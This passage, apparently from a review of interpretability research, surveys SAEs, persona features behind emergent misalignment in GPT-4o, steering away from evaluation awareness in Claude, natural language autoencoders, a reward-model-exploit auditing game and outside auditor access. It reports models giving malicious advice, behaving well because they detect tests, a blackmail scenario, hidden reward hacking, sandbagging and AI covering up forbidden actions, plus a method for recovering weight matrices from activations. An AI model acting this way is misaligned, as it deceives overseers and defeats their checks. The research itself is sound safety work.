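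Features also distinguished the failed run from the successful one before the rewards did. In the successful run, a feature for the tool call that ends a phase of the game began to change at batch 6, and the rewards diverged at batch 9. The researchers found this signal after they knew which run had failed, and they had only one run of each kind. Counting the tool calls might have given the same warning, but only if someone had thought to count them.

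To test whether the hypotheses helped with playing the game, Yan and colleagues added ten of them, with examples, to the system prompt of an untrained Qwen3 agent playing France. The agent averaged 43.65 with them and 38.20 without, a gain of 14.2%. They describe 20 games, ten with each prompt, and report a t-statistic of 2.91 (p = 0.006). But if the reported spreads are standard deviations, ten games per prompt would give a t-statistic of about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The reported value would fit 20 games per prompt. Two of the ten hypotheses, about opposing Germany and taking risks, match ones from the language-model summaries, so the gain can't be credited to the SAE alone.

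### Plausible hypotheses that didn't help people

Many hypotheses sounded useful to the developers who rated them. In a second study, Yan and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses helped people tell which of two passages came from later in training. The 32 volunteers answered first without a hypothesis and then with one. Across 18 hypotheses, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 48.

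Seven of the 12 Meta-Features helped volunteers. The best, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised accuracy to 100%, and the next best, about imperial role-play, raised it by 35 points. But a hypothesis about negotiating in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several pairs of passages contained no foreign language. Only one of the six hypotheses from summaries helped. The worst, that the agent had less and less trouble with its tools, led volunteers to the wrong answer every time.

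These figures are rough because each volunteer answered at most five questions with a hypothesis, an average of fewer than nine answers per hypothesis. Still, experts rated the summaries highest, but the summaries mostly made volunteers less accurate. Investigators therefore can't tell from a hypothesis's plausibility whether people can apply it, and have to test that separately.

### What never appears in the text

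An outside investigator could repeat the Diplomacy analysis on a closed agent's logs without access to the agent's weights, but those logs would probably contain less than the ones Yan and colleagues used. Their logs included Qwen3's written reasoning as well as its messages and tool calls. The Meta-Feature that helped the judges most, by 53 points, marked places where the agent corrected itself mid-thought with words such as "Wait". With OpenAI's API, a customer's reader model could tag only a summary of the reasoning, which might omit these corrections.

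The reader model can also miss things that are in the text. About 4,000 of the features in the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used had no labels. This may be because Goodfire had removed many features related to harmful content, a gap that would matter in a safety audit.

A better reader wouldn't help with information that the model uses but never writes down. Kempf and colleagues studied a version of Gemma fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. Neither the SAE nor the language model found the assumption. Both correctly reported instead that the fine-tuned model's replies were shorter and less detailed. The researchers found that the fine-tuned model never stated the assumption in response to their prompts. They think access to its internals could plausibly have revealed it.

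The same limit applies to an agent's plans. If a Diplomacy agent decided to betray an ally without recording the decision in its reasoning or diary, the reader would have only friendly messages to tag until the attack. The agent's activations might still contain evidence of the decision, since developers have found unverbalized reasoning in the activations of their own models.

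## What have developers found inside their own commercial models?

Developers can study their own models with any method that other researchers use on open-weight ones. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2024 that SAEs work on commercial models. OpenAI has since investigated why a narrow flaw in training data can make a model broadly malicious, and Anthropic has investigated whether Claude behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests.

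### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with security holes, and the model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly.

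Nothing in a wrong answer about brakes mentions robbing banks, so the training data alone doesn't explain the change. Wang and colleagues looked for the explanation in GPT-4o's activations. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers. For each feature $i$, they calculated how much its average activation had risen:

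$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i(\text{fine-tuned}) - \bar{z}_i(\text{original})$$

They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then steered the original model with each feature at every token. Ten features stood out for producing misaligned answers while making no more than 10% of replies incoherent. Subtracting these features' directions from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

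Of the ten features, the one the researchers labelled "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on the model's behaviour, although it ranked only tenth by increase in activation. Its average activation on a single prompt was enough to tell the misaligned models in the study from the rest. Its activation sometimes rose before the models' answers showed any misalignment, and Wang and colleagues suggest using it as an early warning during training.

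Some evidence for the label comes from outside the SAE. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes described taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a worked example of a bad answer, so they suspect that the model already had a representation of such characters and that training strengthened it.

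Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code. A developer could have tried this without examining the model's activations.

The original search ranked features only by how much their activation rose, so it missed those that fell. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes the feature whose activation fell most in misaligned models compared with controls. This feature activates strongly on web pages that explain or instruct, and it reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's usual tone. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model they tried, while the other features that restored good behaviour also made the replies less coherent. Bad fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the model's usual character as well as strengthen a toxic one.

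Comparing two models works only if one of them is not misaligned. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) went on to trace individual misaligned replies to the features that contributed to them. Outside researchers couldn't rerun any of these experiments on GPT-4o. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* examined the question in models that anyone can download.

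### Steering Claude away from evaluation awareness

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave differently. This became a practical problem for Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts from the company's safety report that the model behaved well in all 100 scenarios that gave it a reason to misbehave, but wrote in more than 80 of them that it suspected a test.

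Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent its suspicion that it was being tested. Some were very simple, such as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it also resumed the misaligned actions. The highest rates of misaligned actions were 8% to 9%, although most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Steering with random directions had neither effect, so it is unlikely that steering had just damaged the model.

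*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), treats this as a clear success. In the team's view, Sonnet 4.5 had been choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, and steering revealed a true misalignment rate of roughly 8%. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks instead that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and points out that even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, at about 11%.

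The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, because both predict more misbehaviour when the awareness is gone. The 8% figure may also overstate the effect, since it comes from the most extreme of many settings, and picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate. A score of zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the settings that produced only a few misaligned actions are weak evidence of an effect. The steering did show that the perfect score depended partly on the model's recognising the test, which no one could have shown so directly from its replies.

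### Are SAEs worth the effort?

Nanda and colleagues note that the most effective direction for this job came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from SAEs, despite years of work on dictionaries that were supposed to supply cleaner directions. Their team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then gave them a lower priority. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model with SAEs also went poorly.

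Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than plain activations in an evaluation with 113 classification tasks. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported that SAEs with some parts fixed at random scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on common tests of interpretability, probing and editing. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the concepts the model uses.

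SAEs have also been criticized for leaving out too much of the model. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that researchers were hiding the size of the problem by reporting prediction errors on a linear scale. Increasing a language model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 does far more damage than increasing it from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computing power. He estimated that inserting one SAE at one layer typically made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing how features interact means inserting SAEs at many layers, which could degrade the model further. Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on training SAEs for GPT-4, basically agreed but also wanted to judge SAEs by how well people can explain their features. Nanda replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to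 do properly and that SAEs could be useful anyway. More than a year later, Nanda and colleagues wrote that the approximation error was still significant and showed no sign of going away.

Nanda and colleagues call SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, and nobody in this dispute claims they are useless. They say researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, to uncover planning that doesn't appear in models' written output, and to extract a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Like Peng and colleagues, they would reserve SAEs for discovery, and they advise building a labelled dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

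The two commercial cases fit this advice. Anthropic knew which concept to look for because Claude had written about being tested, and two short sentences were enough to produce a direction. OpenAI started with a change in behaviour and had no obvious concept to look for. Subtracting the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's would also have given a direction to steer with, but it wouldn't have supplied texts showing what else activates that direction. OpenAI's persona label came from such texts. One success doesn't show how often an SAE will contain the concept an investigator needs, and in a later test at Anthropic, described below, the SAE didn't contain it.

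### Ordinary neurons

Researchers developed SAEs because they believed that a network's own parts were too muddled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that this belief was mostly mistaken. Cammarata helped write some of the early papers that persuaded the field of it, and works at Goodfire, the company that trained the Llama SAE used to compare chat models.

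The argument concerns neurons, not the entries of a residual-stream activation. Each layer of a transformer contains a large block of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed direction by that number and adds the result back to the stream. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated ones together.

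Cammarata's first evidence comes from InceptionV1, an old image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Later improvements in network design made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If superposition were what makes neurons hard to interpret, the smallest versions should have had the neurons that were hardest to interpret.

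Preliminary audits of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron responses have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. On this account, much of the remaining apparent muddle arises because neurons begin responding to related patterns as they learn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

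These percentages depend on choices that Cammarata calls debatable, such as how many weak activations to count and whether the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. Including weak activations tends to add related meanings. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata describes the whole idea as a working hypothesis, and Henry points out that its one example from a trillion-parameter model is a hand-picked slice.

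In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful as well as legible. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they chose neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output, with no extra training. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. These are respectable results for a method that needs no dictionary, but as with SAEs, using labelled data still tends to work better when the target is known.

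In a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) praises Goodfire's work and regrets that nobody knows whether it applies to laboratories' models with unpublished architectures, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some of it does. If neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, a developer could interpret its own closed model with far fewer resources, because it could skip training a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

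### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in a few paragraphs of ordinary text, whereas features and neurons come as long lists of parts that someone has to label and combine. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three of Anthropic's models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

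An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted into the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only this explanation and estimates the original activation from it. The reconstructor consists of the model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map with an offset.

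If $h$ is the activation, $t$ is the explanation that the verbalizer $V$ writes and $R(t)$ is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

$$L = \lVert h - R(t) \rVert_2^2, \qquad t \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

This is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, except that the activation is rebuilt from words instead of a few active features. The idea is that if an explanation is enough to rebuild the activation, it must contain much of the same information.

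The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the researchers have both the text it reads and the activation it should return. The verbalizer is harder to train because it chooses whole words, and the error cannot be backpropagated through those choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it by reinforcement learning, with $-L$ as the reward. For their NLAs on open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to lower error. For example, if three explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely.

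When the verbalizer started as a plain copy of the model, it wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. To prevent this, the researchers cut passages of text at random points, recorded the activation of the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the passage so far. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. In early runs without this step, some NLAs got better at reconstruction while their text became garbled. A penalty during reinforcement learning also helps keep the explanations readable.

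The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert h - R(t) \rVert_2^2}{E\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. That is in the same range as the 65% or more that SAE features accounted for in Claude 3 Sonnet, although the models and layers differ.

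### A Russian answer to an English question

NLAs helped researchers investigate an unexplained fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. "Vodka" did not seem to be the trigger, because the NLA's explanations already referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

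Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each of which ended in a different language. The eventual language appeared in the explanations long before the model used it, while other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. The model seemed to treat the user as a non-native speaker whose "real" language it should use. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

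This is better evidence for NLAs than any score, because the training data independently confirmed the hypothesis. Only someone with access to that data could check it, so even an outsider who obtained the activations would have had just a plausible guess.

### Can the explanations be trusted?

Reconstruction error can be low even if the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean, because the verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code in which word order or punctuation carries information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

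A more serious problem is confabulation, since explanations often contain plainly false statements about the preceding text. These errors didn't become rarer with more training. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's explanation included a particular Joseon dynasty chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Explanations were more often right about general themes than about names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

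Researchers can catch an NLA's false claims about a text by reading the text. They can't check its claims about what the model is planning or assuming this way, and those are the claims they want an NLA for. The researchers recommend looking for repeated themes and confirming anything important with another method.

One such method is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour follows. Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house" throughout, along with "carrot" with "cheese", and passed the old and new explanations through the reconstructor. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two reconstructions, they changed the activation at the end of the first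 line to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At high enough strength, the second line stopped ending in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, however, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, or the reconstruction may be too rough.

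The edit could also have made mouse-related words more likely without changing any plan. That objection is weaker for a second experiment, in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation made the model more likely to choose odd numbers over even ones. Both experiments show that an explanation can capture something that affects the output, but they don't show that every sentence in it does.

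*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post by outside critics, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the verbalizer may hallucinate the thoughts an investigator wants to monitor. The objection is fair, because an SAE feature has a known direction and a measurable activation, whereas an NLA's sentence is the output of another large language model, whose own training influences what it writes. The editing experiments address the objection case by case, with considerable effort.

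The reconstruction objective may not be the best way to train a model to read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer direct questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Models that had first learned only to reproduce the preceding few words often did as well as those that started from an NLA, and took less compute to train. But simple changes to a question's wording moved the question-answering models' scores by as much as ten percentage points, and the models could confidently invent answers based on what the question suggested. An NLA gets no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence than the same answer from a question-answering model.

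### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6

Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test, but a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used NLAs to look for this in Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run of this scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation contained the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

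To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token and had a language model judge whether it referred to an evaluation. They counted the model as aware of being evaluated in a transcript if any of the 50 explanations referred to one. Two researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. The table combines their results with those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work.

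| Transcripts | Share with NLA-measured awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real coding sessions inside Anthropic | 4% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected an evaluation. The 4% for coding sessions comes from two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

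Nobody can observe what the model assumed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. They first steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness in six evaluations, using a direction taken from the difference between a prompt that described a test and a matched control. The measure rose and fell accordingly in all six. Part of this result may be weak evidence, because the NLA could simply be detecting the direction that the researchers had added. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This second test is more persuasive because it changes only the prompt.

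The percentages are still hard to interpret. If 50 tokens are checked per transcript and the tokens are independent, a rate of 26% requires only about 0.6% of explanations to mention an evaluation. Checking 100 tokens would give a higher rate. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, probably because the random sample missed the few relevant sentences. Some explanations also named SWE-bench, but the verbalizer is itself a Claude model that has knowledge of the benchmark, so it might add the name when the activation represents only the coding task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain everything, because the verbalizer receives one activation and not the whole conversation, but they describe that as speculation. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate the probability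 that the model thinks it is being tested.

### An audit with a known answer

In an auditing game, researchers know what the auditor should find because they trained it into the model. One game used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had earlier trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some of its training text described an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons. An auditor wins by discovering that the model's odd behaviors come from its knowledge of these flaws.

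The auditor in the new test was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With NLAs and no access to the audited model's training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found the behaviour described in the NLA's output as a known reward-model bias.

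SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game. Their features identified particular quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Auditors had succeeded earlier with an SAE trained on text that included the invented study, but this time Anthropic trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text only. An SAE can easily lack a feature for a concept that was rare in its training data, which is a weakness in a tool valued mainly for discovering unexpected concepts.

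The NLA had an advantage because both of its parts began as copies of the doctored model and so already contained traces of the study. The verbalizer's text may therefore come partly from its own knowledge rather than from the activation it was given. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the secret, but it matters more if someone uses the explanation as evidence of why the model wrote a particular reply.

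The result also depended on the layer. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model included individual biases but never the concept of reward-model bias, which appeared only with an NLA trained just before the midpoint. The researchers knew where to look from earlier work on the same model. They had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. An auditor that could search the text containing the invented study did well without any interpretability tool, because searching for "reward model" turned up the study almost at once, and NLAs added nothing. NLAs are most useful when the cause is missing from the data an investigator can search, though even then the auditor failed at least 85% of the time.

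NLAs also require a lot of compute, which limits their use. According to Anthropic, training one means running reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and reading each activation takes hundreds of tokens. This makes it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a long transcript.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic has also developed a way to translate activations into words that takes much less compute. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change in an activation at a middle layer would affect the model's output. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Averaging these tables over many tokens gives one linear map for each layer, which translates an activation into a list of words that it makes the model more likely to produce. The list can include a concept the model is using to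 reach an answer, even if the model never writes it.

Some tokens produce very noisy tables that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into clusters, compute a separate table for each and learn how much weight to give it, which mostly means ignoring the bad clusters. The resulting J++ lens more reliably picked out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and it still uses a single multiplication per layer. Because a lens returns separate words rather than sentences, as an NLA does, it can't express how two concepts relate, but its output also leaves less room for a made-up account.

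### New priorities at DeepMind and Anthropic

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped pursuing a complete account of how networks compute and had turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They were disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involved large models, long reasoning and agents using tools.

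Their new rule is to pick a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated. They don't rule out full reverse-engineering, but they consider it one bet among several and think researchers should judge it by results on such tasks.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this standard works against understanding. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of work, and the results then have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it, so the only work that survives is whatever beats those methods on the chosen task. The argument has some force for basic research, which may take years to prove useful. But DeepMind's year with SAEs shows the opposite danger, since the team learned little from improving reconstruction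 scores about whether the dictionaries were useful.

Anthropic followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

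Lindsey's reasons have more to do with what the models now do than with disappointment. Reading a model's output and written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems, because models do more of their work internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such incidents, researchers often need to work out what the model was representing when it acted.

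Outsiders can check many of the methods. Anthropic has released code and trained NLAs for several open models, along with the J++ lens, and anyone can try persona features or neurons on a model such as Qwen. But outsiders can't rerun the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, look for the toxic persona in GPT-4o or test whether Opus 4.6 treats a quarter of SWE-bench problems as evaluations. Lindsey lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment as one reason for the team's new direction. When Anthropic publishes such an explanation, the public can examine the reasoning but can't check the activations behind it.

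## How could outside investigators look inside without being given the weights?

An investigator can study a model's activations without a copy of its weights. The developer can run the model on its own machines, let the investigator send in prompts or code, and return activations, feature values or a single score. Letting the investigator read and change more reveals more about the model, but limiting this access means the investigator has to trust the developer more.

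### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (AL) for outsiders who test models before release. Each level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, written reasoning, training checkpoints, versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, safety measures | At least 20 business days |
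| AL2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the investigator's own data, control over sampling | Deployment settings, methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients, to view and change | Contents of the training data, full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each internal number. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box, AL2 grey-box and AL3 white-box access. Their wider classification counts observing activations as grey-box, but they leave it out of their list for AL2, so a developer could meet AL2 without letting anyone observe activations.

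*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the access levels differently. Grey-box access gives partial visibility, such as written reasoning, sampling probabilities or some activation patterns. White-box access adds full activations, the weights and the architecture. Outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers training data, source code, logs and internal documents. Written reasoning, which is black-box in the other scheme, is grey-box here, so an auditor who reports "grey-box access" may have seen no activations.

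Neither scheme mentions sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the main SAE tasks fit into both.

| Task | What the investigator needs | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read features on supplied prompts | Feature values from the developer's dictionary | AL3 | Grey-box |
| Train a new dictionary | Activations for millions or billions of tokens | AL3 | White-box |
| Steer or ablate | Write access while the model runs | AL3 | White-box |
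| Trace a behaviour to its origin in training | A way to search the training data | AL3 | Outside-the-box |

The first task requires much less access than the others, because the developer can return a short list of active features and keep the activations and feature directions private. The last task can matter as much as examining activations. Anthropic's explanation of why Claude answered English prompts in Russian became convincing only when its researchers found the faulty examples in the training data.

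### Why auditors want internals and developers resist

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, build on that argument. An auditor can test only a tiny part of what users might type, so the results depend on how well the auditor chooses the prompts. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. An investigator who can alter activations may bring out behaviour that none of the test prompts would. A probe may help show that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

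Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from open-weight models. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. In one often-cited experiment, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, and a team with only an API did not. This doesn't show whether the weights made the difference, because a text search of the training data can reveal a hidden objective like this one without any interpretability tool.

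Developers worry first about theft of the weights. Activations can give away more than they appear to. Carlini and colleagues could recover a commercial model's output matrix $W$ only up to an unknown matrix, because they didn't know the last-layer activations. Suppose an investigator has both the activations and the scores for $d$ tokens, where $d$ is the length of an activation. With the activations as the columns of $H$ and the scores as the columns of $Q$,

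$$Q = WH, \qquad W = QH^{-1}$$

provided the activations are linearly independent. Apart from rounding errors, this gives $W$ exactly. For activations of 4,096 numbers it takes 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words of English. The same calculation works for any other weight matrix if the investigator can see the numbers going into it and the numbers coming out. Reading the residual stream at a single layer exposes much less, since several nonlinear steps separate one layer from the next. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless warn that activations and gradients could help an attacker recover parts of a model, perhaps even its weights.

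A competitor could also use activations for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one. Each activation supplies thousands of numbers to imitate, whereas a reply supplies one token at a time. Studying which features are active in real use raises a privacy problem, because investigators label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, and those would be customers' messages. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

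Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards from other industries can probably keep these risks acceptable, and they suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers. That is plausible for a small number of vetted investigators, but harder to argue for a public service, where anyone could use many accounts to collect activations.

### Five ways to let investigators in

Investigators could work in the developer's offices, on company computers and under monitoring, with some of the tools that employees use. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "clean rooms" used in company mergers, where a few people examine confidential data in an isolated environment. Investigators on site could in principle train dictionaries, steer the model and ask the engineers what a result means. The company has to trust them with a great deal, and its staff have to supervise them. The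 company may also be able to watch the tests and prepare for the next ones, so Brundage and colleagues want audit environments that prevent it from observing or influencing the tests.

One very uncertain estimate is that a limited audit lasting weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a longer one with grey-box access costs $1 million or more. Continuous audits with white-box access to every model could cost several million dollars a year.

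A second option is for the developer's staff to run queries for the investigator, who sends prompts and asks, for example, whether features related to deception are active. This exposes almost nothing and costs little, but staff choose the layer and the dictionary. The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 showed that a tool trained at the wrong layer, or a dictionary trained on the wrong text, can miss the concept that explains a behaviour. An investigator who receives only the answer "no" can't tell whether the concept was absent or the search was poor. Companies have already used a weaker version of this, in which they answer questions with formal statements called attestations. For instance, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own.

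Remote execution gives the investigator more control. The open-source library NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, use this design for large open-weight models. A researcher writes a short program that specifies a layer and what to do with the activation there, such as saving it, applying a probe or adding a steering direction. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF's servers, which run the model, carry them out when the computation reaches that layer, and return only the values the researcher asked to save. The researcher doesn't need a powerful computer and never downloads the weights.

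A closed developer could copy this design but would need to control what the programs return. Without limits, a program could save the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix, and an investigator could solve for the matrix as above. The developer might allow only probe scores, feature counts and averages over many tokens, and keep any newly trained dictionary on its own servers. It would have to pay for the computing and for someone to review the code, and strict limits could block legitimate experiments. NDIF has not had to set such limits, because the weights of its models are already public.

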